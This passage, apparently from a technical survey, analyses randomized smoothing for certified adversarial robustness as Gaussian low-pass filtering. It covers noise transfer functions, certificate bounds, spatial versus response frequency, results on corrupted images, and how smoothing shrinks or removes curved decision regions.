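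The argument's conclusion does not follow from its second step. The label depends on whether the score is above or below one half, not on its slope. Filtering a single wave reduces its slope and its height above one half by the same factor, so the distance to the boundary stays the same. Choosing the label then restores the sharp jump that the filter removed.

Its first premise isn't generally true either. The score ½ + ½cos(πx/50) has period 100 and changes very slowly, but an input at 24.95 is only 0.05 from the boundary at 25. Smoothing at σ = 0.5 keeps 99.95 percent of the wave's amplitude and doesn't move the boundary.

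The argument worked in the ripple example because the slow part of the score, on its own, gave the right class a clear lead. Filtering helps when a fast ripple obscures such a lead, but it can't create one that the slow part lacks.

This also explains why stronger noise can shrink the certified radius. For the wave of period 1, the radius at a peak is largest at σ ≈ 0.13, where it is about 0.139, or 31 times the radius at σ = 0.5. Weaker noise than this leaves a larger lead but allows a steeper slope. As σ rises above 0.13, the lead shrinks faster than the allowed slope does.

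### Why attenuation alone gives no certificate

After smoothing, a wave of height a has a slope of at most a‖ω‖₂exp(−σ²‖ω‖₂²/2). This bound is largest at ‖ω‖₂ = 1/σ, where it equals about 0.61a/σ. One could try to certify a classifier by adding up this bound over all its waves.

The transfer function does not depend on how high the waves are. Multiplying the base score by 1,000 leaves the filter unchanged but makes every slope 1,000 times as steep. The certificate therefore requires scores between 0 and 1, and smoothing a network's raw outputs, which have no fixed range, would not give the same radius. Measuring the heights instead is infeasible for images, because a grid with only ten frequencies for each CIFAR-10 input coordinate would contain 10^3072 waves. Even for a bounded score, the heights can add up to infinity, as they do for the hard periodic score above, whose waves have heights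 proportional to 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on.

The Lipschitz proof avoids this by working with the weights directly. If k is the weight function and f is any score between 0 and 1, the slope of the smoothed score in direction v is at most

½ ∫ |v·∇k(u)| du.

For the Gaussian, this is the familiar 0.40/σ. The bound doesn't require decomposing the score into waves, and it holds however the waves of a bounded score combine.

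The certificate also relies on the weights being a probability density, so they are never negative and add up to 1. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) includes this condition in its general definition of smoothing, which combines a 0-or-1 function with a non-negative smoothing measure.

An ideal low-pass filter leaves every frequency up to some limit Ω unchanged and removes everything above it. On the score with the ripple it would do better than the Gaussian. With Ω = π, it would remove the ripple entirely and keep the full height of the slow wave. In one dimension its weights are

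k(x) = sin(Ωx)/(πx),

which are negative over half of the line. No random noise has a negative probability, so one can't apply this filter by adding noise and averaging. A filter with some negative weights could still be estimated by drawing points in proportion to |k| and counting some of them negatively, but here even that fails, because the integral of |k| is infinite.

The output of an ideal low-pass filter need not be a valid score between 0 and 1. Applied to a half-space with its boundary at 0, the filter with cutoff Ω = π gives 1.089 at x = 1 and −0.089 at x = −1. Φ⁻¹ is undefined at both values, so the usual radius formula cannot be applied.

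Worse, the slope of the filtered score has no upper limit, because the integral of |k′| is also infinite. A hard score that alternates at roughly the cutoff frequency, with its phase reversed at x, can make the filtered score arbitrarily steep at x if the pattern extends far enough.

No choice of noise gets close to the ideal filter. For any angle θ, 1 − cos 2θ is at most 4(1 − cos θ). Setting θ = ω·z and averaging over symmetric noise gives

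1 − H(2ω) ≤ 4(1 − H(ω)).

Noise that keeps 99 percent of a wave of period 4 must also keep at least 96 percent of the wave of period 2 in the same direction, and at least 84 percent of the wave of period 1. Noise that left a wave unchanged would also leave the waves with two, four and eight times its frequency unchanged. Adding noise therefore cannot preserve a classifier's slow variations almost perfectly while removing variations only a few times faster.

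### Uniform and Laplace noise

The earliest smoothed classifiers did not use Gaussian noise. According to *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020), Cao and Gong drew uniform noise from a hypercube around the input. Each coordinate of such noise is equally likely to take any value between −a and a. Laplace noise, whose density in each coordinate is proportional to exp(−|z|/b), has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise. For a wave along a single coordinate, the transfer functions are

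- Gaussian: exp(−σ²ω²/2)
- Laplace: 1/(1 + b²ω²)
- uniform: sin(aω)/(aω).

With a and b chosen so that each kind of noise has standard deviation 0.5, the factors are:

| Period | Gaussian | Laplace | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.735 | 0.764 | 0.719 |
| 2 | 0.291 | 0.448 | 0.150 |
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.168 | −0.137 |
| 0.5 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.048 | −0.091 |

All three reduce slow waves by almost the same factor, because at low frequencies the factor depends mainly on the variance. The factors differ much more for fast waves, and Laplace noise lets through 23 times as much of the wave of period 1 as Gaussian noise does.

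Uniform noise inverts that wave. The score ½ + ½cos(2πx) becomes ½ − 0.069cos(2πx), so the smoothed classifier returns B wherever the base classifier returns A, and vice versa. When the averaging window, which is 1.73 wide, is centred on a peak, it contains one whole period, which averages to one half. The rest of the window lies mostly in the troughs on either side and pulls the average below one half. Gaussian and Laplace noise can't invert a wave, since their transfer functions are always positive.

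In high dimensions the direction of the wave matters too. With independent noise in each coordinate, the transfer function is the product of one factor per coordinate. For a wave of period 1 spread evenly over the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image, the product is about 0.007 for all three kinds of noise. The values agree because ω·z is a sum of thousands of small independent terms, so by the central limit theorem it is nearly Gaussian for each kind of noise.

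But this agreement doesn't carry over to the certificates. The bound ½∫|v·∇k|, which for uniform noise counts the jumps in density at the faces of the cube, gives the following steepest possible slopes:

| Noise | Along one coordinate | Spread over 3,072 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Laplace | 1.41 | 1.13 |
| Uniform | 0.58 | 32 |

With uniform noise, the limit on how steep the smoothed classifier can be is lowest along one coordinate and by far the highest along the diagonal. A small diagonal move shifts the cube of possible noisy copies outward at all 3,072 of its leading faces at once, and a base classifier could return A only in the thin layers just beyond the original faces. Such a classifier combines a vast number of waves in different directions, so the factor for the diagonal wave alone doesn't determine how steep the smoothed classifier can be.

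With uniform noise, the smoothed score changes by at most the sum of the absolute changes to the coordinates, divided by 2a. Laplace noise also suits this sum as a measure of length, and Lecuyer and colleagues had already used Laplace noise to certify robustness under it before Cohen and colleagues showed that Gaussian noise naturally goes with Euclidean length. The transfer function partly explains the link between Gaussian noise and Euclidean length. Among noise with independent coordinates, only Gaussian noise with equal variances has a transfer function that depends only on the length of ω.

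### Gaussian filtering as a measuring tool

Several papers use Gaussian averaging over input space to study or clean up neural networks, without certifying anything. *Frequency Principle* (2019) uses it to test whether networks learn low frequencies before high ones. It convolves the training labels with a Gaussian and measures the distance between the network's output and these smoothed labels during training. If the network learns low frequencies first, this distance should fall and then rise as the network starts to fit the higher frequencies in the original labels.

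*Phase-shifted Adversarial Training* (2023) applies the same method to adversarial training, because a full Fourier transform of high-dimensional data would take too much computation and memory. It subtracts the filtered labels from the original labels to get their high-frequency part, does the same for the network's outputs, and compares the two high-frequency parts. Unlike randomized smoothing, which averages over the whole input space, both methods average over the points in a dataset, so they measure only frequencies that the data are dense enough to show.

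*Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) derives the penalty that noise added during training implicitly adds to the loss. It finds that this penalizes networks with high-frequency content, most heavily in the layers closest to the output. This suggests that a base classifier trained on noisy images may have less high-frequency content for the filter to remove. The result is about the effect of training and does not cover certified radii.

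*DAVE* (2026) uses the filter to clean up attributions, which are maps of how much each part of an image contributed to a network's output. The method averages an intermediate quantity over small Gaussian perturbations of the input, and the paper explicitly describes this average as a low-pass filter and a convolution. Attenuation is a reasonable goal here because the map is meant to be viewed, and no later step turns it into a label.

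### Filtering a predicted density

Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) state the equivalence between Gaussian filtering and randomized smoothing as a lemma in *Smoothing-Based Conformal Prediction for Balancing Efficiency and Interpretability*. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent. When the answer is a number, a common method estimates its probability density and keeps all values where the density exceeds a threshold. If the density has many peaks, the resulting set can consist of separate intervals and be hard to interpret.

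They therefore pass the density through a Gaussian low-pass filter before applying the threshold. By the lemma, averages of a Lipschitz function over n noisy copies of an input converge to the filter's output as n grows, uniformly over all inputs. The limit is needed only because the average is sampled, since the exact expectation equals the filter's output for any bounded score. A hard score isn't Lipschitz, but its averages still converge at each input by the law of large numbers.

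The filter acts on the density as a function of the answer y. A smoothed classifier filters a function of the input x, so the experiments don't test adversarial robustness. They do show what a Gaussian filter does to regions defined by a threshold. On synthetic data with seven peaks, stronger filtering had the following effect, with coverage staying between 89 and 91 percent:

| σ | Average number of intervals | Average total length |
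|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.85 | 21.8 |
| 1 | 2.51 | 16.2 |
| 2 | 1.74 | 16.5 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 22.5 |

Moderate filtering removed spurious peaks and made the sets shorter. Very strong filtering merged everything into one broad interval.

Zheng and colleagues also prove that filtering never increases the number of times the function crosses a fixed threshold. For a classifier with one input variable and two classes, this means that smoothing can remove boundaries but never add any. The proof relies on a 1948 theorem by Isaac Schoenberg, which holds only for a special class of weight functions that includes the Gaussian and Laplace densities. Zheng and colleagues quote it as if it held for every integrable weight function. It fails, for example, when the noise is always close to +5 or −5, with equal probability. If a score is 1 on [−1, 1] and 0.45 elsewhere, the smoothed score is about 0.73 around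 both 5 and −5 and 0.45 elsewhere, so the single region where the score exceeds 0.5 becomes two.

Even for Gaussian noise, the result holds only in one dimension. In two dimensions, a region made of two large discs joined by a thin bridge can split when smoothing removes the bridge. The result also requires the threshold to stay the same. On one real dataset, the average number of intervals rose from 1.36 to 1.49 after filtering, because the original density was zero over large regions and the threshold had dropped to zero with it. A two-class classifier's threshold is always one half, so this problem doesn't arise.

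Another of their theorems resembles the ripple example. It concerns a function g that stays clear of the threshold, plus a ripple ε sin(kx) high enough to cross it. Filtering removes the extra crossings once the remaining ripple is too small to reach the threshold. The idea is right, but the printed height of the remaining ripple, ε exp(−2π²σ²k²), mixes two frequency conventions. That exponent is correct for a frequency in cycles per unit of distance, but the k in sin(kx) is 2π times as large, so the height should be ε exp(−σ²k²/2).

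The difference is large enough to make the theorem false as printed. At σ = 0.5 and k = 1, the printed formula gives 0.7 percent of the ripple remaining after smoothing, but the correct figure is 88 percent. If g lies 0.5 above the threshold and the ripple has height 1, the filtered function therefore still crosses the threshold in every period. The proof is valid with the corrected exponent.

### Fourier weights on binary inputs

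Explanations of a classifier's output often list features, such as patches of an image. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, study whether the prediction stays the same when more features are added to those listed. They use a Fourier analysis in which each input is 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it is absent. The waves are functions χ_S, one for each set S of features, equal to +1 if an even number of the features in S are present and −1 if an odd number are. The number of features in S, called the order, plays the role of frequency.

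The closest analogue of Gaussian noise flips each input bit independently with probability q. Averaging over the flips multiplies the wave χ_S by ρ^|S|, where ρ = 1 − 2q and |S| is the wave's order. If q is 10 percent, a wave of order 1 keeps 80 percent of its height and one of order 10 keeps 11 percent. This averaging is a true low-pass filter, because flipping bits is adding noise (with 1 + 1 = 0) and averaging over added noise is a convolution.

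Jin and colleagues use a different kind of noise, which keeps each feature with probability λ and otherwise removes it. Removal multiplies the input by noise instead of adding noise to it, so the average isn't a convolution and the waves don't stay separate. They prove that a wave passes part of its weight to the waves for smaller sets:

χ_S becomes the sum, over all subsets T of S, of λ^|T| (1 − λ)^(|S| − |T|) χ_T.

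At λ = ½, for example, smoothing turns a wave of order 2 into the sum of one quarter of itself, one quarter of each of the two waves of order 1 that it contains, and the constant ¼. Three quarters of its weight therefore moves to lower orders.

Contributions from different waves can cancel, however. A score that is 1 only if two particular features are both present contains waves of orders 0, 1 and 2. After masking it is simply λ² times the original, because both features survive with probability λ², so every wave shrinks by the same factor. (The paper uses this score as its worked example, but the coefficients printed there don't match, apparently because of a sign error.)

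They also limit how much weight can remain at order k or above. The total absolute weight at those orders is at most the original total times the probability that at least k of n features survive. For the 196 image patches used in the experiments and λ = ½, that probability is about 0.1 percent at order 120 but practically 1 at order 50. The bound is therefore weak when k is well below λn.

Because the waves mix, the analysis uses a different set of building blocks, each of which is 1 if all the features in a set T are present and 0 otherwise. Masking multiplies each of these by λ^|T|, so each is again simply attenuated. This gives a lower bound on the stability rate, the fraction of possible additions of up to r features that leave the prediction unchanged. If the bound is 1 − Q/γ before smoothing, it becomes 1 − λQ/γ afterwards, where γ is the distance of the score from the decision threshold.

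This theorem has the same gap as the low-pass argument, since it assumes the same γ before and after smoothing. Suppose the score is 1 if one particular feature is present and 0 otherwise, with a threshold of 0.5. When the feature is present, masking with λ = 0.6 lowers the score from 1 to 0.6, and so lowers its distance to the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1. Masking therefore multiplies changes in the score by 0.6 but multiplies the distance to the threshold by 0.2. The theorem supports a claim of greater stability only where smoothing preserves that distance. The paper's experiments don't depend on this assumption, because they measure the stability rate directly. In them, masking with λ of at least 0.5 generally made predictions more stable, most clearly for two convolutional networks.

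## Frequencies in an image and frequencies in a classifier

The word "frequency" also describes detail within a single image. An image is a function of two coordinates that gives the brightness at each position. Broad shapes and gradual shading make up its low spatial frequencies, while sharp edges and fine texture contribute high ones. The transfer function of Gaussian smoothing applies instead to the frequencies of a classifier's score, which is a function of the whole image.

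*Frequency Principle* calls frequencies in an image image frequency and frequencies in a classifier response frequency. *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization* (2024) warns that researchers widely confuse the two. Someone who confuses them might conclude that smoothing a classifier removes fine texture because it removes high frequencies. Two simple scores show that this doesn't follow.

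### A texture score and a brightness score

In grey pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, a checkerboard pattern V with entries 1/32 and −1/32 has length 1. The score ½ + (V·x)/32 depends only on the finest texture that a picture x can contain, but it changes slowly with x. Raising it from 0 to 1 requires turning a black-and-white checkerboard into its negative, a move of length 32. Because the score is linear and the noise averages to zero, Gaussian smoothing leaves the score unchanged, apart from tiny corrections near 0 and 1, where it is clipped. Blurring the picture along its rows with weights ¼, ½ and ¼ cancels the checkerboard, so the score becomes ½ for every picture, apart from effects at the edges.

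Let m be the average brightness of the picture, and take the score ½ + ½cos(64πm). The score ignores texture, but it repeats whenever m rises by 1/32, about 8 brightness levels out of 255. Adding 1/32 to all 1,024 pixels moves the picture a distance of 1, so the score has period 1 in input space. Smoothing the score at σ = 0.5 reduces the wave's height to 0.7 percent of its original value, whereas blurring the picture leaves the score unchanged.

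In a wave cos(ω·x), the vector ω has one entry per pixel, so it can be viewed as an image. Its length determines how quickly the score changes, and its pattern determines which spatial frequencies the score depends on. In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) varied length and pattern independently by adding such waves to the training labels of CIFAR-10 and measuring how readily networks learned them. Networks learned slow waves before fast ones, and they learned waves most readily along the low spatial frequencies that are common in natural images. The training data can therefore link the two kinds of frequency, even though they are defined separately.

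Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also tracked the scores along straight lines between pairs of test images. More accurate networks' scores varied more slowly between images of the same class and more quickly between images of different classes. A good classifier thus needs some high frequencies in its score, even if it uses only the broad shapes in an image.

### Why training with noise favours broad shapes

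The discrete Fourier transform splits a picture into wave patterns of unit norm, each with its own spatial frequency. A pattern's coefficient is the amount of that pattern in the picture, and the square of the coefficient is its power. Switching from pixel values to coefficients amounts to rotating input space, and Gaussian noise with the same variance in every coordinate has the same distribution after any rotation. Every coefficient of the noise therefore has expected power σ², whatever its frequency. Engineers call such noise white. Rotation also preserves length, so a certified radius applies equally to perturbations of every spatial frequency.

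In natural pictures, power falls roughly as 1/f², where f is the number of cycles across the picture. (Sun, Mehra and colleagues give this exponent for the amplitude in *A Spectral View of Randomized Smoothing under Common Corruptions*, but it usually describes the power.) For a 32 by 32 grey picture whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, the rule gives a power of about 3.1 at one cycle and 0.012 at 16. Noise with σ = 0.5 has a power of 0.25 at every frequency, so it is stronger than the picture above about 3.5 cycles.

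A linear model shows how training responds. Suppose it predicts the label from the coefficients by least squares, and different coefficients are uncorrelated. The weight on each coefficient is then its covariance with the label, divided by its variance S. Adding noise to the training pictures leaves the covariance unchanged but raises the variance to S + σ². Training with noise therefore multiplies the weight by S/(S + σ²). For the picture above, this gives:

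| Cycles per picture | Power S | Weight kept, σ = 0.25 | Weight kept, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 98% | 93% |
| 4 | 0.19 | 76% | 44% |
| 8 | 0.048 | 44% | 16% |
| 16 | 0.012 | 16% | 5% |

The same problem arises with a neural network, even though it isn't linear. Fine patterns in a noisy picture are mostly noise, so relying on them causes errors during training.

This loss of fine texture comes from training, not from the Weierstrass transform, which leaves a linear texture score unchanged. A classifier trained without noise can rely on fine texture, but it is then easy to attack because pictures contain so little fine texture, even when the texture score changes slowly. If the sign of one coefficient determines the label, the classifier is a half-space, and its certified radius is exactly the size of that coefficient. In the same picture, the typical size is 1.8 for the broadest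 patterns and 0.11 for the finest.

### Noise, fog and contrast

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, tested how training changes which spatial frequencies real networks are sensitive to. On CIFAR-10, they compared ordinary training with adversarial training and with training on noisy images, with the noise level drawn at random between 0 and 0.1. They then added a single wave pattern with an L2 norm of 4 to each colour channel, which typically changes a pixel value by 0.125, and recorded the error rate for each spatial frequency. The ordinarily trained network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The other two were far more robust at high frequencies and slightly less robust at the lowest ones.

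The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-10-C, a set of test images with common corruptions at five severities. Noise changes all spatial frequencies equally, while fog and reduced contrast mainly change the low ones. Accuracy, averaged over the severities, was as follows:

| Test images | Ordinary training | Training with noise | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter on the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
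| Uncorrupted | 96% | 94% | 87% | 92% |
| Shot noise | 68% | 92% | 83% | 74% |
| Gaussian blur | 73% | 79% | 82% | 89% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 73% | 82% |
| Reduced contrast | 82% | 57% | 77% | 69% |

The last column gives results for a network whose input first passes through a fixed filter that removes high spatial frequencies. Its accuracy moved in the same direction as with noise training for all four corruptions. This is good evidence that a preference for low frequencies explains much of the trade-off.

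But a corruption's spectrum doesn't fully explain how it affects a classifier. Yin and colleagues also trained a network on random noise with the same average spectrum as fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency patterns, yet its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74 to 46 percent. They suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies, which make up little of a natural image, but can't easily learn to ignore low ones.

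The adversarial perturbations that fooled the ordinary network were spread across all spatial frequencies, not just the high ones that make up fine texture, while those that fooled the adversarially trained network were mostly low-frequency. Yin and colleagues conclude that removing high frequencies from the input, for example by JPEG compression, is not a defence, because an attacker can search for errors among the frequencies that remain.

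More recently, *FastDINOv2* (2025) again found that adding patches of Gaussian noise to training images biases a network towards low frequencies. Combining these patches with a schedule that starts on low-resolution images raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.1 to 57.5 percent. *Frequency Regularization* (2025) produced a similar bias without noise, by penalizing large weights. That network performed better than the baseline on low-resolution images, but its accuracy fell faster under Gaussian noise. A preference for low frequencies is therefore not enough to make a network robust to noise. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) also separates this preference from robustness, in networks trained using neural data.

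How much a network needs high spatial frequencies also depends on the data. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026), removing them had little effect on accuracy for most datasets, but a larger effect for CIFAR-10 and TextileNet. *Natural Jammers* (2026) finds differences between images even for a single network. Some of the network's predictions depended entirely on high frequencies, but on another group of images, accuracy fell only from 100 to 85.1 percent when a filter removed everything above 50 cycles per image, out of a possible 112.

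### Certified radii on corrupted images

Sun and colleagues extended these tests to smoothed classifiers, in work that first appeared as *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (2021). They certified predictions on images that were already corrupted, and averaged the certified radius over the test set, counting a wrong prediction as 0. The high-frequency group of corruptions includes noise and JPEG artefacts, the middle group mostly consists of blurs, and the low-frequency group includes fog, snow and reduced contrast. The noise level was 0.25 for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for ImageNet:

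| Dataset and training | Uncorrupted | High | Middle | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noise only | 0.461 | 0.435 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| CIFAR-10, noise and consistency penalty | 0.535 | 0.520 | 0.451 | 0.346 |
| CIFAR-10, FourierMix and two-level penalty | 0.535 | 0.521 | 0.473 | 0.384 |
| ImageNet, noise only | 0.600 | 0.385 | 0.228 | 0.155 |
| ImageNet, noise and consistency penalty | 0.736 | 0.581 | 0.382 | 0.220 |
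| ImageNet, FourierMix and consistency penalty | 0.751 | 0.564 | 0.389 | 0.242 |

With noise training alone, low-frequency corruptions reduce the average radius by 35 percent on CIFAR-10 and by 74 percent on ImageNet. This doesn't violate any certificate. A certificate for a foggy image covers small changes to that image. It doesn't guarantee the same label for the clear image, which is usually much farther away than the radius.

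The averaging is probably not the main cause of the weakness, because the networks that Yin and colleagues trained with noise had it without any averaging at test time. Sun and colleagues also found it with interval bound propagation, a certification method that tracks the range of values through each layer and doesn't average over Gaussian noise. Reduced contrast may still interact with the averaging. Halving the contrast of every picture halves the distances between pictures, so noise at σ = 0.25 then obscures as much as noise at σ = 0.5 would at full contrast.

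Their proposed remedy, FourierMix, takes the Fourier transform of a training image, multiplies each amplitude by a random factor close to 1, and shifts each phase by a small random amount. After transforming back, it mixes the result with a randomly rotated, shifted or otherwise distorted copy, combines several such mixtures, and blends them with the original. FourierMix changes each frequency's amplitude in proportion to what the image already contains, whereas white noise adds the same expected power at every frequency. Training also penalizes inconsistent predictions across the altered images and, in the two-level version, across noisy copies of each altered image.

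The full method raised the average radius over all CIFAR-10-C corruptions by 27 percent, from 0.363 to 0.460. Most of the gain came from the consistency penalty, since noise training with the penalty but without FourierMix reached 0.439. On ImageNet, the corresponding figures were 0.256 for noise alone, 0.395 with the penalty and 0.399 with FourierMix added. As expected from its design, FourierMix raised the radius for low-frequency corruptions, by about a tenth on both datasets, but it remained far below the radius for uncorrupted images.

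Existing sets of corrupted images cover the spectrum unevenly, so Sun and colleagues also built 192 test sets, one for each combination of 16 central spatial frequencies, four degrees of spread and three severities. When both methods used the two-level penalty, FourierMix gave average radii on these sets 11.8 percent larger than those from AugMix, an earlier augmentation method.

### A filter before or after the noise

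One can also deliberately filter the input of a smoothed classifier. *Filtered Randomized Smoothing* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) does this for a network that identifies how a radio signal encodes its data. The signal varies over time, and its frequencies play the same role as the spatial frequencies of an image. In the paper's dataset, clean signals have most of their energy at low frequencies, while the energy of standard attacks is spread over a wider range of frequencies.

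Write T for the filter. The smoothed score depends on whether the filter comes after or before the noise:

- after the noise: E[f(T(x + z))], which is the Weierstrass transform of f∘T at x
- before the noise: E[f(Tx + z)], which is the Weierstrass transform of f at Tx.

A filter applied after the noise is part of the base classifier, like clipping pixel values, so the guarantee still holds. The filter can change the scores pA and pB, and therefore the radius.

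If the filter comes first, a perturbation δ passes through it before reaching the smoothed classifier. The filter multiplies the length of δ by at most its Lipschitz constant L, so a radius R around the filtered signal guarantees only a radius R/L around the original.

For a linear filter, L is the largest factor by which it multiplies any frequency. Zhang and colleagues use a Butterworth filter, a standard low-pass design. With its gain at zero frequency set to 1, it multiplies frequency ω by 1/√(1 + (ω/ω_c)⁴), where ω_c is the cutoff. The largest factor is 1, so L = 1 and the certified radius is R. A perturbation at the cutoff frequency shrinks by a factor of √2, so it could be up to 1.41R long, but an attacker can choose a lower frequency.

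A smaller L increases the radius only if the scores do not fall too far. For example, a filter that halves the whole signal has L = ½. Since f(x/2 + z) equals f((x + 2z)/2), using this filter is the same as smoothing the classifier x ↦ f(x/2) with noise level 2σ. The radius therefore doubles only if the scores stay as high under twice as much noise. Zhang and colleagues also note that reducing L often lowers accuracy.

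*Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (Park, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) shows that even routine processing after the noise is added can have a large effect. In a keyword-recognition test at σ = 0.0025, clipping the noisy recordings to a fixed range made the total change to each recording about 270 times as large as the noise alone. The share of recordings with a correct label and a positive certified radius fell from 92 to 80 percent. The certificates remained valid, but they applied to the network and the clipping together. Adding noise to spectrogram-like features instead of to the recording gives a radius in feature space, which Park and colleagues warn against reporting as robustness to changes in the sound.

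For radio signals, Zhang and colleagues report that filtering combined with Gaussian noise raised accuracy under attack by an average of 19.37 percent against single-step gradient attacks and 18.21 percent against multi-step ones. These figures are weak evidence of how the defense would perform against an attacker who takes the gradient through the filter and concentrates on the frequencies it lets through. The filter also works poorly for some signals. For single-sideband amplitude modulation, one of the eleven encoding schemes, it kept about 10 percent of the clean signal's power but 50 percent of the attack's.

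The evidence that filtering improves certified accuracy is weaker. Zhang and colleagues measured certified accuracy at σ = 0.001 with 10,000 noisy copies, applying the filter after adding the noise. They conclude that filtering improves on both adversarial training and ordinary randomized smoothing, but when they discuss the certified results, they claim an advantage only over adversarial training.

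## What smoothing removes from a classifier

Smoothing leaves a flat decision boundary in place, but it moves curved ones and can remove small regions. For example, a class that occupies the interval [−1, 1] disappears once σ exceeds about 1.48. The heat equation describes how much a classifier loses this way.

### Curved boundaries

Smoothing a hard two-class classifier means averaging its 0-or-1 score with a Gaussian, then returning class A wherever the average exceeds one half. In 1992 Merriman, Bence and Osher proposed the same two steps for simulating how surfaces move. Their method, threshold dynamics, repeats the steps many times with a narrow Gaussian (Esedōglu, Ruuth and Tsai, 2007, *Threshold Dynamics for High Order Geometric Motions*). *The thresholding scheme for mean curvature flow and de Giorgi's ideas* (2019) defines the result of each iteration as the function that equals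 1 where the Gaussian average of the previous function exceeds one half and 0 elsewhere, so each iteration produces a two-class smoothed classifier.

If class A's region is a disc of radius r and the input is on its edge, fewer than half of the noisy copies land in the disc, because the tangent line at the input splits the copies evenly and the disc lies entirely on one side of it. At a distance s along the tangent, the gap between the tangent and the circle is about s²/(2r). Noise along the tangent has mean square σ², so the average gap is about σ²/(2r). The input has to move inward by about that distance before half of its noisy copies land in the disc. At σ = 0.5, smoothing therefore reduces the radius of a disc from 2 to about 1.94.

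In d dimensions, a boundary can curve in d − 1 perpendicular directions. The curvatures in suitably chosen directions are its principal curvatures, each equal to 1/r for a ball of radius r. Their effects add up, so for small σ the boundary moves by

(σ²/2) × (sum of the principal curvatures).

The boundary moves inwards where the region bulges and outwards where it has a dent. In *Second Order Threshold Dynamics Schemes for Two Phase Motion by Mean Curvature*, Zaitzeff, Esedoḡlu and Garikipati (2019) derive this shift and the next term in the expansion for surfaces in three dimensions. Including the two-dimensional version of that next term changes the disc's loss only from 0.0625 to 0.064.

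Smoothing acts on the shape of an almost flat boundary much as it acts on a score. At σ = 0.5, a wave of period 1 keeps only 0.7 percent of its height, so a ripple of height 0.05 shrinks to about 0.0004. Sharp corners lose more than gentle curves. The tip of a right-angled corner in the plane retreats by 0.77σ, or 0.39 at σ = 0.5. This loss is proportional to σ instead of σ², so halving σ only halves the loss.

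Repeating the two steps with ever narrower Gaussians gives motion by mean curvature, in which each point of the boundary moves at a speed equal to the sum of its curvatures. According to *Threshold dynamics approximation schemes for anisotropic mean curvature flows* (2025), Evans, and separately Barles and Georgelin, proved that the method converges to this motion. *A simplified threshold dynamics algorithm for isotropic surface energies* (2018) describes the motion as gradient descent on the size of the boundary. Smoothing a classifier amounts to a single, much larger step of the same kind.

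A matching result holds for one step of any size. It concerns the chance that noise carries an input from outside A's region to inside, summed over all inputs outside. Zaitzeff and colleagues note that a threshold step never increases this total. The smoothed classifier, treated as a new hard classifier, therefore has labels that are no more sensitive overall to the same noise than the base classifier's. Smoothing achieves this by removing detail from the boundary.

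### Regions that vanish or split

Smoothing completely removes a small, isolated disc of one class. The smoothed score at the centre of a disc of radius r is 1 − exp(−r²/(2σ²)), which is below one half when r is less than 1.18σ. At σ = 0.5, the smoothed classifier never returns the class of such a disc if its radius is below 0.59.

Scale-space theory studies how the features of a function change as Gaussian smoothing gets stronger. Its basic results for two classes follow from the heat equation, which makes the score at each point rise or fall according to the sum of its second derivatives. These derivatives are never positive at a local maximum, so the score there cannot rise. Similarly, the score cannot fall at a local minimum. Neither class can therefore gain a new region separate from those it already has.

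This is also why smoothing never adds a boundary in one dimension. A region could split only if a local minimum inside it fell below one half.

In two dimensions, smoothing can also split a region by removing a narrow bridge. Suppose a dumbbell consists of two discs of radius 2, with centres 8 apart, joined by a straight bridge 0.4 wide. At the middle of the bridge, the smoothed score is lowest along the bridge's length but highest across its width. The curvature across the width is much stronger, so the score there falls as σ increases. It drops below one half at σ ≈ 0.30 and reaches 0.31 at σ = 0.5. By then the dumbbell has split in two, although most of each disc's edge has moved inward by only about 0.06.

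### Balls and cones in high dimensions

Curvature costs far more when a boundary curves in thousands of directions at once. CIFAR-10 images have d = 3,072 inputs, so Gaussian noise at σ = 0.25 has a typical length of σ√d, or about 13.9. A ball-shaped region needs at least this radius to keep a majority even at its centre. Away from the centre, the noise is nearly perpendicular to the line from the centre to the input, so it adds about σ²d = 192 to the squared distance from the centre. A ball of radius R therefore shrinks to a radius of about √(R² − 192):

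| Original radius | Radius after smoothing |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99.0 |
| 50 | 48.0 |
| 20 | 14.4 |
| 14 | 2.0 |
| 13.8 | region vanishes |

*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko et al., 2021) proves that with c classes, a region of any shape inside a ball of radius R vanishes when σ exceeds R√c/√d. Enlarging a region never lowers its smoothed score, so a region inside the ball can score no higher than the ball. The factor √c accounts for the possibility that a class wins with a score just above 1/c.

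This condition is sufficient, but regions usually vanish at weaker noise. For two classes and a ball of radius 1 in 50 dimensions, the theorem gives σ = 0.2, while a numerical calculation gives 0.141. The number of classes also matters less than the theorem implies, because the length of the noise vector hardly varies in high dimensions. In the CIFAR-10 example, a ball of radius 13.6 has a score of about 10 percent at its centre, so the minimum radius falls only from 13.9 with two classes to 13.6 with ten.

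At σ = 0.5, the minimum radius for two classes is 27.7, which is also the radius of the smallest ball that contains every possible CIFAR-10 image. A class whose region lies inside that ball therefore vanishes at any higher noise level. The looser condition of Mohapatra and colleagues gives a limit of σ = 0.707. Under either limit, a useful base classifier must return the right class on noisy inputs that lie well outside the range of real images.

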